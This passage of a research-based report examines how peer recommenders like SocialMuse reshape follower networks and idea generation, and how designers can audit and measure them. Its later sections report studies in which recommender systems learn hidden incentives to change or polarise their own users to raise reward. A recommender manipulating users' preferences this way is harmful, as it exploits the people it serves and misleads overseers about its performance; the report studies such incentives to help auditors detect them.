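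Because of feedback, the effect of a single round of recommendations is also a poor guide to whether a network will centralise or decentralise in the long term. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* that many simulations use static networks, which leave feedback out.

### Why a creativity objective can push either way

If most people start with the obvious answers, an idea that is far in meaning from one person's ideas is far from nearly everyone's. Baten and colleagues found in earlier work that the most creative people's ideas tend to be far from the common ones. A recommender that maximised semantic distance would therefore send most users to the same few people, many of whom already attract the most followers.

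A term that penalises redundancy counteracts centralisation by making an alter less attractive as more egos follow them. Whether the network centralises or decentralises depends on the balance between this penalty and the distance scores. Suppose six alters have distance scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for every ego. Eighteen egos arrive one by one, and each accepts the two alters with the highest scores after subtracting a fixed penalty for each follower an alter already has.

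| Penalty per existing follower | Final followers of the six alters | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18, 18, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.025 | 15, 11, 7, 3, 0, 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 | 0.20 |

The control networks in the SocialMuse trial had an average coefficient of 0.32. Against that baseline, a penalty of 0.025 would centralise the network, 0.05 would leave it about the same, and 0.1 would decentralise it. The penalty determines how evenly followers are spread, even if the designer chose it only to improve ideas.

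SocialMuse has no explicit penalty of this kind, because its model learned the balance from data. Retraining it on a task where good sources matter more and overlap matters less could reverse the effect. A designer therefore can't assume that a creativity recommender will decentralise a network just because SocialMuse did.

Centralisation also depends on which group is used to calculate redundancy. If a research site counts overlap only among students in the same department, it could send each of them to a different famous professor. The students would then have more varied sources, but the site would become more centralised, as on Tumblr.

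On a large site, popularity can also affect recommendations before the creativity model ranks anyone. If the site uses a friend-of-friend search to shortlist candidates for each user, people with many followers will appear on far more shortlists than others. A redundancy term can then rank the less popular people on a shortlist higher, but it can't add anyone who isn't on it.

The table gives the direction to expect from each choice, compared with having no recommender unless it states another comparison.

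| Design choice | Expected direction | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend-of-friend recommendations | More centralised, if popular people otherwise grow more slowly than in proportion to their followers | Field data: Twitter and IBM |
| Ranking by the chance of acceptance | More centralised | Inference from field data: Twitter users' response to popular accounts |
| Mixing topics with friends of friends and reshuffling the list | Recommended links go to more popular people than spontaneous ones, but similar users make more varied choices | Field data: Tumblr |
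| SALSA or collaborative filtering on a follower network | More centralised, quickly | Simulation |
| Adamic-Adar or random selection among friends of friends | More centralised, slowly | Simulation |
| Node2Vec | Less centralised | Simulation |
| Ranking posts by reactions across the whole site | Visibility more concentrated than when ranking by date, largely regardless of connections | Simulation |
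| Ranking posts by reactions, mainly among followed accounts | Visibility more concentrated than when ranking by date, mostly on well-connected people | Simulation |
| Maximising semantic distance alone | More centralised | Theoretical argument; no field data or simulation |
| Balancing inspiration against redundancy | Either way, depending on the balance; less centralised with SocialMuse | Laboratory experiment and the worked example above |

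## Judging whether a change in group structure is a harm

A change in a network's structure is neither good nor bad until the designer knows its effects, and three questions cover most of them:

1. **Creative output.** Do people have better ideas, and does the group as a whole have a wider range of them?
2. **Visibility.** Who gains or loses an audience, how much does this matter to them, and does it reflect the quality of their ideas?
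3. **Other work.** Does the group use the same connections to solve problems, make forecasts or coordinate, and does it get worse at any of these?

A reasonable rule is to compare each of the three with the counterfactual baseline and call the change harmful if any is worse by more than a margin the designers chose beforehand. A harmful change may still be worth making, but the designers then have to say who it leaves worse off. A single overall score would hide this, because the students who get better ideas are not the people who lose followers.

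### What people choose for themselves

In the 2019 experiment by Baten and colleagues, free choice drew egos to the same strong performers, and most of the switching came early. Egos replaced an average of 0.97 of their two alters after the first round and 0.30 after the fifth. By the end, 13 of the 36 alters had gained followers.

The egos mostly chose their alters sensibly. The rarity of an alter's ideas correlated at 0.80 with the alter's final popularity. Rarity and novelty ratings together explained 72% of the variation in popularity on held-out data, although this figure is a little inflated because the egos supplied the novelty ratings themselves. But the egos could not notice that those who shared both alters were becoming more similar, because they never saw each other's lists.

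### Spreading attention a little or a lot

*Creativity in social networks is enhanced by 'Goldilocks' dispersal of ideators' visibility* (Baten, Aslin and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment with altered follower counts that supplied some of SocialMuse's training data. The experiment tested whether a group does better when its members spread out. The researchers recruited 312 people for four trials, each with 6 alters and 72 egos, and randomly divided the egos in each trial into four conditions of 18. One condition showed no follower counts, and the researchers used the egos' choices there to get a true ranking of the alters. Another showed the true counts. The partial condition swapped the counts of the top and middle pairs of alters, and the extreme condition reversed the whole ranking.

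The false counts changed whom people followed. Differences between conditions in an alter's displayed count correlated at 0.52 with differences in the followers the alter actually gained. The Gini coefficient was lowest in the extreme condition. In the partial condition, followers were more evenly spread among the top four alters than among all six, but the researchers report no significant fall in the coefficient for all six. An auditor who watched only the overall coefficient could easily have missed this change.

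The change in the partial condition nevertheless helped. Egos in that condition had significantly more non-redundant ideas than those in each of the other conditions, and their groups produced the most distinct ideas. Egos in the extreme condition had the fewest non-redundant ideas and the lowest Creativity Quotients. Creativity Quotients in the partial condition were not significantly higher than in the conditions with no counts or true counts. This fits the idea that the partial condition mainly stopped people from duplicating each other, since the quotient doesn't depend on what others write.

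The statistics probably overstate the strength of the evidence somewhat, because the tests treat an ego's five rounds as independent observations and the experiment used only four sets of alters. But the two shifts in attention had opposite effects, which is hard to explain if all that matters is how evenly people spread out.

### Why the most even network had the most overlap

Baten and colleagues measured redundancy with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of ideas two people share by the number of distinct ideas they have in total. If Ana lists a doorstop, a drum and a bookend, and Ben lists a doorstop and a paperweight, they share one idea out of four, so the index is 0.25. The average overlap between egos was lowest in the partial condition. It was highest in the extreme condition, even though followers were most evenly spread there.

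If overlap came only from shared sources, the extreme condition should have had the least overlap. The researchers' explanation is that this condition sent egos to the weakest alters, who tended to list obvious ideas. Someone who has already thought of using a brick as a doorstop gains little from reading "doorstop" and lists other obvious uses. Eighteen people can do this separately, with different alters, and still produce similar lists.

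Some evidence supports this. Egos had higher Creativity Quotients when their alters' ideas overlapped less with what the egos had already written on their own (a correlation of −0.32). The correlation for non-redundant ideas was weaker (−0.11) and not significant.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The extreme condition ranked highest in overlap and was significantly higher than the partial condition, but its difference from the condition with true counts was not significant (p = 0.072). The scoring may also have raised the measured overlap, because two egos who both add nothing after reading the alters' ideas count as overlapping completely, and uninspired egos may have added nothing more often. Either way, a designer can't infer redundancy from follower counts and has to compare the ideas themselves.

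### People who gain or lose an audience

The false counts also affected reputations. An alter's ideas tended to get higher average ratings when the alter's displayed count went up, even though the ideas were identical. The correlation was small (0.11), but it suggests that an alter who loses visibility may also lose some credit for the same work.

The alters had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't measure how much losing an audience hurts. On a research site, the same number of follows can also matter much more to one person than to another. If a recommender moves 100 follows from a professor with 5,000 to a student with 50, the professor loses 2% of their audience and the student's triples. If the follows come from a researcher with 200 instead, that researcher loses half.

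It also matters why a professor loses students. The loss is easier to defend if the software sends students elsewhere because most of them already know the professor's ideas than if it does so because of the professor's gender or an accident of how it selects candidates.

### Solving problems together

A research group also looks for correct answers, and a structure that suits brainstorming may not suit that task. Most experiments on problem solving vary a network's efficiency. In an efficient network, only a few steps separate any two people, so solutions travel quickly. Such a network can be fully centralised, with everyone talking only to one central person, or not centralised at all, with everyone talking to everyone.

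In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated people who copied more successful neighbours while working on a complex problem. Efficient networks did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone adopted a decent solution before anyone had found a better one. Mason and Watts later ran 256 web experiments with groups of 16 people, and reported in *Collaborative learning in networks* that efficient networks did better, even on a problem that should have favoured inefficient ones.

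The disagreement is smaller than it looks. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) points out that Mason and Watts found higher average earnings in efficient networks but no significant difference in the chance of finding the best solution.

How people learn from each other probably explains much of the rest. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups of 100 in which each person looked at the solutions of three contacts. In some groups people considered the best solution they saw, and in others the most common one. They adopted it only if it beat their own solution, and otherwise tried changing one detail of their own. Inefficient networks did better when people copied the best solution, because that rule already spreads solutions fast enough. Copying the most common solution is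 slower and leaves more time to explore, so efficient networks did better under that rule.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, found a similar reversal in a different way. Their simulated people could copy a neighbour's solution or ask what the neighbour, with different skills, would try next. People arranged in a line did better than a fully connected group when they mainly copied, and worse when they mainly collaborated. More collaboration improved the group's best solution, but too much of it lowered the average and left the worst member further behind. A designer therefore has to decide whether the group needs one excellent solution or good solutions from everyone.

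Both reconciliations rest on simulations, but one experiment with people fits them. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 data science competitions in which participants adopted only better solutions. Groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions.

The same structure can also help with one stage of a task and hinder another. *Facts and Figuring* (2014) describes a detective game in which some networks were clustered, meaning that a person's contacts were also in contact with each other. A strongly clustered network gathered facts with less duplication than unclustered ones, but clustered groups proposed fewer different theories. The published version, *Network Structure and Performance in Information and Solution Spaces* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), explains that knowing what others know makes searching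 more efficient, while seeing their theories draws people towards the same interpretation.

*Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment* (Bernstein, Shore and Jang, 2023), the largest of these experiments, gave 1,620 people a murder mystery in which the early clues pointed to the wrong suspect. More centralised groups were better at changing their minds, but only when information flowed both ways, which matters for follower networks. An earlier version of the study, *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems* (Shore, Bernstein and Jang, 2019), explains that centralisation helps because people at the edges can't influence each other directly. Some of them therefore stay independent enough to notice the right answer, and the people at the centre pick it up and spread it.

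On a site where stars rarely follow their followers back, the second step would mostly fail. Centralisation could still help such a group coordinate, a known benefit listed in the 2019 paper, but it probably wouldn't make the group more adaptable.

### Estimates and forecasts

Groups also pool their judgements, for example about which project will win funding. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is one person's estimate, *x̄* the average of all *n* estimates and *θ* the true value, then

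$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, measured as their variance. Suppose the truth is 50 and two people say 40 and 70. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The diversity is 225, so the group's squared error is 25, which matches its average estimate of 55. Discussion can make individuals more accurate but the group less accurate if it removes too much diversity. Stimulation and redundancy have opposing effects in much the same way.

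Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, tried to improve this balance by changing who saw whose estimates. They put 704 people into 44 groups of 16 to forecast ten events, such as whether bitcoin would fall below $30,000. One algorithm, which tends to decentralise a network, shielded the people with the highest and lowest estimates from influence and showed their estimates to people near the middle. Another, which tends to centralise it, showed the most extreme estimate on the side the group favoured to the three people with the most extreme estimates on the other side. A third paired people so that no two met twice. In the control condition, connections stayed fixed.

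The preregistered test found no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.503). An unplanned analysis of how much each group's forecasts improved through discussion favoured the decentralising algorithm (p = 0.044), but the result did not hold under two other measures of error. The groups leaned towards the right outcome in only 228 of 440 forecasts, so there may have been little knowledge to share.

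Simulations based on 54 earlier estimation tasks suggest why no structure was best overall. The centralising algorithm did best on 31 tasks, typically those with very lopsided initial estimates, and the decentralising one did best on 15 with more symmetrical estimates. Averaged over all the tasks, the networks were almost equally accurate. So a recommender that spreads people out could improve some of a group's forecasts and worsen others, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect.

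### Networks with AI members

Some of the members a recommender suggests may be AI systems, and follower counts alone won't reveal a shift of attention towards them. For *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues arranged people, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or a mixture of both on a five-by-five grid. Over 25 rounds, participants chose a neighbour's short story, elaborated on it and passed it on. Another 100 people rated the stories.

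The mixed network started with much less diversity than the AI-only network but finished with the most. People tended to keep the original characters and plot, while GPT-4o dropped them and drifted towards cosmic themes, so the mixed network drew on both. Yet its stories averaged 2.33 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.48 for people alone and 3.57 for GPT-4o alone. Ratings improved over time in the mixed network but not among people alone.

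Greater diversity therefore did not raise the stories' creativity ratings, so a designer needs to measure both diversity and rated creativity. The experiment can't show how structure affects either, because the grid never changed. Each condition also seems to have had only one network, since 25 positions over 25 rounds account for all 625 stories. The model used, GPT-4o, is far behind current models.

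### Whether to intervene

The partial condition in the follower-count experiment beat the condition without counts, so people's unaided choices were not the best the group could do. This makes sense because following a star benefits the follower, but the resulting redundancy hurts the whole group. People also make up their minds early. In the 2019 experiment, first-round novelty ratings alone predicted 60% of the variation in final popularity, so people might never have noticed an alter who improved later. A site that displays follower counts also already influences its users, so leaving them alone isn't a neutral choice.

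But users are good at finding strong ideators, and the extreme condition did worse than no intervention at all. The links people choose may also have value that an outsider can't see. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes an evacuation game in which experienced players had built their own networks. When 567 newcomers played in exact copies of those networks, they did no better than the original players had in their first round. The newcomers having had less practice may partly explain this, but the shape of the network was not enough by itself.

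The method used to change the structure is a further difficulty. The partial condition worked by showing people false follower counts, which no honest site could do. SocialMuse made the network more even through recommendations that people were free to ignore, which is much easier to justify.

Changing what people do may also be simpler than changing whom they follow. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of 16 language-model agents play the Mason and Watts game on eight different networks. A one-sentence instruction to randomise the first round raised the group's payoff by more than three times the estimated difference between the networks. People may not respond as strongly, but a site could test a prompt such as "suggest something your colleagues would not" before changing who follows whom.

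When people are generating ideas, the evidence favours a mild intervention that spreads attention among good sources and leaves the final choice to the user. There is much less reason to intervene when they need the best available answer, such as which statistical test to use, because it does no harm if they all arrive at the same one.

### From half an hour to a real community

Egos in the creativity experiments spent only 30 minutes generating ideas, which is too short for an alter who loses followers to give up or for a newly visible one to improve with feedback. Either effect could outweigh the measured ones, and Baten and colleagues call for longer studies with practical creative problems.

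The right amount of spreading in the laboratory doesn't carry over to a large network either. The partial condition moved attention from the top third of the alters to the middle third. On a site with 10,000 researchers, the stars might be the best few dozen, and the same move would send their followers to roughly average sources. Spreading attention among the best few hundred might be closer to what worked in the laboratory, but the experiments did not test this, and the researchers who ran them say the best level for a large network is still unknown.

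Burton and colleagues are similarly cautious about their algorithms, which they present as a proof of concept, not something to deploy. Small experiments are better at refuting general rules than at establishing them. One network that became more even and less creative refutes the rule that decentralising always helps, but four trials with household objects can't establish that partial decentralisation will help a community of researchers.

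## Whether the system is rewarded for changing the group

Two recommenders can make a network equally centralised, one because centralisation raises its score and the other as a by-product that has no effect on its score. Better optimisation of the first will probably centralise the network further. Follower counts look the same in both cases, so an auditor has to examine how the designers score, train and select each system.

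A structural change can relate to the score in three ways:

- **It makes no difference.** A site matches students to researchers by topic. Famous professors have written on most topics and collect most of the followers, but the system would score just as well if they didn't.
- **It raises the score in the same step.** A site predicts how many new ideas a student will have next, and it suggests a less popular researcher because sharing fewer sources raises that prediction at once.
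- **It raises the score only later.** This month's recommendations change who uses the site or how they connect, and next month's scores rise because the group has become easier to score well on.

A delayed reward is the most worrying because it can favour changes that help nobody. Suppose a site maximises the average marginal distinct idea count over several months, and the count falls by 0.13 for each additional person, as it did in the SocialMuse trial. Driving away half of an 18-person group would then lower the average position from 9.5 to 5 and raise the average count by 4.5 × 0.13, or nearly 0.6 ideas. That is more than the 0.46 that SocialMuse's recommendations added, but the smaller group would have fewer ideas in total.

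*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses causal diagrams to find where a system is rewarded for changing something. Each arrow in a diagram runs from a cause to its effect. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through that thing, to the system's score. "Incentive" here means only that the change would improve the score, not that the system desires it.

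### SocialMuse's horizon

For each of its 15 hypothetical networks, SocialMuse predicts a score from inputs it calculates, including the Gini coefficient and the clustering of the egos. A recommendation can therefore serve SocialMuse's one-step goal by changing the network's structure. But SocialMuse is not rewarded for an even network in itself, and if its model had learned to associate centralisation with more new ideas, its recommendations would favour centralisation.

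The score covers one ego in one round, so it does not reward effects on later rounds. Baten and colleagues used a single trained model for every participant and round, so the trial's results did not feed back into training. They chose that model for its accuracy on data from earlier experiments, which none of the candidate models could have influenced. SocialMuse therefore gained no reward from preparing the network for later rounds. This conclusion is based on the published design, as the trial did not test for incentives.

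A longer horizon could change the recommendations. Suppose one pair of alters would lead to 3.0 new ideas this round and 2.0 in the next, while another would lead to 2.8 and then 2.6. SocialMuse would pick the pair worth 3.0. A system that gave the next round a weight of *γ* would pick the other pair whenever

$$2.8 + 2.6\gamma > 3.0 + 2.0\gamma$$

which means whenever *γ* is above one third. The arithmetic is the same whether the later gain comes from an ego learning to think more broadly or from competitors leaving the site.

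### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls a shift in an algorithm's data "auto-induced" when the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or by changing who reads it so that the remaining readers are easier to predict. Such a shift can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts by making drivers brake.

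The researchers call an incentive hidden if the algorithm learns to behave as though the incentive did not exist. Training on immediate results usually hides incentives to affect the future. But designers often add an outer process that compares several versions of the algorithm and keeps the best, which can reward effects that each version's training does not.

To detect this, Krueger and colleagues devised a "unit test", a simple task with a known right answer. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent half a point now and gives it one point in the next step. Constant cooperation averages 0 points per step, and constant defection averages −0.5. Since the agent is supposed to maximise only its immediate reward, it passes by defecting. Frequent cooperation means the training has somehow rewarded it for affecting its own future.

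Ordinary one-step training almost always passed. Population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, often failed when the population was large and copying was frequent. A learner that has been cooperating starts the scoring step with an extra point, so selection tends to copy it.

The failure can also have causes other than selection. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. Its agents usually repeated their last move, so they tended to be cooperating when they received the benefit of having cooperated before. These failures required a particular starting set-up, but they show that setting the horizon to one step does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

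A company could reproduce the selection problem with ordinary software. Suppose it runs 20 one-step recommenders at 20 universities for three months and keeps the four with the highest idea counts. A version that drove away prolific students would have a good chance of being kept. The company would be selecting for results over three months, even though each model would optimise only one step ahead.

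As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners among copies of the environment so that the benefits of each learner's earlier actions go to another learner. In the unit test, this reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations.

In the researchers' simulation of a news site, people became more interested in whatever the site showed them and used it more if they liked its articles. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers think swapping is unsuitable when the copies become different from each other, because the best action in one may be wrong in another. Twenty universities would probably have this problem too. Farquhar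 and colleagues later found that swapping slowed the drift in readers' interests at first but increased it in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Retraining creates a feedback loop even when nobody compares versions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence their own targets. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, as in the earlier case of the little-known researcher recommended to 300 students.

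Let *L*(*θ*, *φ*) be the average error of model *θ* on the data that people produce while model *φ* is in use. A stable point *θ<sub>S</sub>* and an optimal point *θ<sub>O</sub>* then satisfy

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta,\theta_S) \qquad\qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta,\theta)$$

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that it would produce. "Optimal" refers only to this error, so an optimal model may be bad for users.

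In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a site predicts a probability *p* that a student will follow a recommended researcher. The site displays the researcher more prominently when *p* is higher, which makes the actual probability of a follow 0.6 + 0.2*p*.

| Model | Predicted probability | Actual probability | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
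| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

If the site starts by predicting 50%, it observes 70%. After retraining, it predicts 70% and observes 74%, then predicts 74% and observes 74.8%, approaching the stable point. The optimal model overstates the probability, but its error is lower because the extra prominence makes students' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict.

In *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". Retraining in the example reduces error only by learning. But if the company tried both models on live users and kept the one with the lower error, it would choose the one that steers. Krueger and colleagues found the same selection effect, which here occurs in a model that only makes predictions. How much a company can gain by steering depends on its influence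 over users, which *Performative Power* (2022) calls "performative power".

The designer can easily check stability by fitting the best possible model to current data and seeing whether it beats the one in use. But passing this check is weak evidence that the model is a good one, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. A recommender that suggests only famous professors will gather little data about anyone else, so retraining may keep leading to the same choices. To know whether another model would be better, the designer needs to know what data that model would have produced.

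Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that a stable point can be the worst possible choice. In a simple case, a model with setting *θ* has a loss of *θ*²/2 − *θz*, where lower is better, and using the model makes the outcome *z* equal to 0.75*θ*. Each retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.75. If *θ* starts at 1, the loss rises with each retraining from −0.25 towards 0, its value at the stable point, *θ* = 0. The case is artificial, but it shows that a system that has stopped changing has not necessarily reached a good setting.

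### What long-horizon recommenders do in simulations

Many deployed recommenders still optimise for short-term engagement, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), but companies have begun to plan further ahead. The paper describes work at Spotify on listening habits that develop over months. A site for researchers would also have good reasons to optimise for the longer term, because a source of inspiration may take months to prove useful. However, the system may then be able to increase its reward more easily by changing users than by serving them.

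*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a Q-learning system trained to maximise clicks over 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. The simulated users included a polarising effect, so that showing partisan users articles from the other side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later. With left-wing users, the system mostly spent the first quarter of the session finding out their views. For the next quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then recommended left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not do this with centrists, whom such articles did not polarise.

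A crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then kept recommending the most successful source got about as many clicks as the system did. The system therefore learned to polarise people for little or no gain over a harmless alternative. A peer recommender could behave similarly if its designers rewarded improvement from month to month, starting students on uninspiring alters so that later ones produced a bigger gain.

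In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared long-horizon and myopic systems. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited the content they expected to see, and users with certain preferences made more predictable choices.

| Engagement over the session, judged by | Myopic system | Long-horizon system |
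| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system achieved 31% more engagement by the usual measure, but users would have found its choices worthless by the standards they started with. This shows that engagement can rise because the system has changed what people want. The result alone doesn't prove harm, since people can have good reasons to change their tastes.

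Both studies used simulated users, and the researchers designed the simulations so that changing those users would increase the system's reward. The studies therefore show that long-horizon systems can learn to change users, but not how often this happens on real sites. Neither study included a follower network.

### Why myopic optimisation is not enough

SocialMuse's designers built only myopic systems, which don't plan ahead. This removes the incentive to cause later changes, provided that retraining and selection don't bring it back, but the changes can still happen. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic system pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly.

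Farquhar and colleagues more cleanly separated the incentive to change readers' interests from the change itself. Using Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, they trained recommenders without rewarding them for changing those interests. Interests still drifted, but more slowly, and the recommenders lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they showed people the same topics more often.

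The researchers conclude that removing the incentive to change something is sufficient only if that thing is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. This sense of "stable" is unrelated to stable points in performative prediction. Follower networks probably fail this condition, because every accepted recommendation changes them. Twitter's friend-of-friend recommendations favoured popular accounts without any reward for centralisation.

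Myopia can also lead to fewer ideas. In the example with two pairs of alters, the myopic choice produces 5.0 ideas over two rounds, while the other choice produces 5.4. If the extra ideas come from egos learning to think more broadly, banning planning gives up a real benefit. A short horizon is still a sensible default when nobody can say which later changes would be good, but the designer has to measure those changes either way.

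### Questions for an auditor

1. **How far ahead does the score look?** The auditor should check the training objective and any later targets, such as a bonus for users who are still active after three months. If the score covers only the next step, later changes are by-products unless retraining or selection rewards them.

2. **Where do the retraining data come from?** If most of the data come from people who were following the system's advice, good accuracy may only mean that the model has reached a stable point. The auditor should ask how much of the data comes from people who chose unaided or received random recommendations.

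3. **How do the designers choose between versions?** Old data that no candidate could have influenced give no credit for changing users. Live results do, and the longer each comparison runs, the more time a version has to benefit from its own effects. This applies equally when a manager picks the version with the best quarterly figures.

4. **Which inputs can the recommendations change, and when?** In SocialMuse, a recommendation changes follower counts and clustering in the round it applies to. It can also change the variety of the ego's ideas, which is an input to the next round's prediction. A long-horizon version would therefore have an incentive to influence how people think as well as whom they follow.

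If the answers suggest a delayed reward, the auditor can adapt a definition from Kasirzadeh and Evans into a test. The designers train one copy of the system in a realistic simulation and another in a simulation where recommendations don't affect people's later preferences or connections. If the two copies consistently give different advice in the same situation, the system has learned to exploit its influence.

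## Measuring the effect on group structure

Knowing what a recommender is rewarded for isn't enough to predict how much it will change a network. To measure the change, a designer has to choose structural measures before launch, decide what to compare them with, randomly assign whole networks to have the recommender or not, and keep measuring after it is switched off.

### Measures beyond the Gini coefficient

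The Gini coefficient is a sensible starting point, but very different networks can have the same value. Four other measures fill most of the gaps:

- **Share held by the top few.** On a large site, this could be the share of all follows that go to the most popular 1% of people.
- **Overlap in inspiration sources.** This is the average number of alters that two egos have in common. An alter with *d* followers is a shared source for *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs of egos, so the designer adds this up over all alters and divides by the number of pairs, which is 153 for 18 egos.
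- **Clustering.** A researcher with four contacts has six pairs of contacts, and if three of those pairs are linked, the researcher's clustering coefficient is 0.5.
- **Links between groups.** One version takes the share of a group's follows that stay inside the group and subtracts the group's share of users. If qualitative researchers make up 10% of a site and send half their follows to each other, they score 0.40. A score of zero means that they follow people regardless of group.

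The first two measures separate the two networks that earlier had the same coefficient of 0.31.

| Followers of the six alters | Gini coefficient | Share held by the top alter | Alters shared by two egos, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 17% | 0.59 |
| 12, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 15, 6, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.31 | 42% | 0.92 |

Overlap is probably the most useful of these measures for a creativity objective, because group structure leads to redundancy mainly through shared sources. On a large site, it makes sense to calculate overlap only among people who work on similar problems, since it does no harm if a chemist and a historian follow the same person.

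### The counterfactual baseline

Because follower networks also change without a recommender, the effect on any measure *m* at time *T* is

$$\text{effect}_T = m_T(\text{with recommender}) - m_T(\text{without})$$

If a site's Gini coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.33 in a year but would have reached 0.35 without the recommender, the recommender's effect is −0.02. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same network, so the designer has to estimate the 0.35 from similar networks without a recommender.

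Zhang and colleagues simulated networks to observe both terms. Each network began with 100 people in two equal groups. Five newcomers arrived at each step and formed links with some strangers, then with some friends of friends. While a recommender was on, everyone received suggestions and accepted about half of them. One recommender suggested random friends of friends, and the other favoured people with similar characteristics.

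Clustering was already falling in these networks when the recommendations began at step 50, so comparing step 400 with step 50 made the friend-of-friend recommender's effect on clustering look about twice as large as it was. The same comparison suggested that the similarity recommender had lowered clustering, when it had raised it.

The choice of baseline can also reverse a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Abebe and colleagues on connecting friends of friends. This can leave a network less segregated than at the start, but more segregated than if the same number of links had formed at random. The designer should compare a recommender with having none when deciding whether to keep it, but random recommendations are a better baseline for judging its choices.

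### Why randomising individuals misleads

In an ordinary A/B test, a site gives the recommender to a random half of its users and compares them with the other half. This can't measure the effect on centralisation, because both halves follow people in the same network, so there is only one set of follower counts and nothing to compare it with.

The test can also misestimate the effect on the number of ideas because of interference, which occurs when one person's treatment affects other people's outcomes. Suppose a recommender helps students in two ways. Better-matched sources add 0.2 ideas for each student who gets recommendations. Less crowded sources add 0.3 ideas for every student if the whole site has the recommender, and 0.15 for every student if half of them have it. In a test on half the students, the treated group gains 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 ideas per student and the control group gains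 0.15. The measured difference is 0.2, although a full launch would add 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 ideas per student.

Treating more students doesn't help, because the benefit of less crowded sources reaches both groups equally and cancels out. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, found the same pattern in simulated social networks where people post more when their friends do. In networks without very popular members, tests measured about half of the launch effect when peer influence was at half the level that would make posting grow without limit, and only a tenth at nine tenths of that level. Longer tests did not close the gap. The problem was worse for features that added links, as a peer recommender does.

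Interference can also make a recommender look more effective than it is. If treated and control students share one pool of ideas, each new idea a treated student finds leaves one fewer for the control students.

Statistical corrections only partly solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues simulated A/B tests and adjusted the results for interference, the tests still greatly underestimated the friend-of-friend recommender's effect on clustering. In most settings, the estimates became less accurate over time.

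Two recommenders can also affect each other through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment in which control users began to consume more recent content, although their algorithm had not changed. Each version in a trial should therefore train only on data from its own users.

### Randomising whole networks

The best solution is to assign separate networks, such as unconnected student communities, to different versions of the recommender. If the site is one large network, the designer can divide it into clusters with few links between them and randomly assign each cluster to a version. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) explains that assigning versions by cluster reduces bias but increases variance, because there are fewer units to compare.

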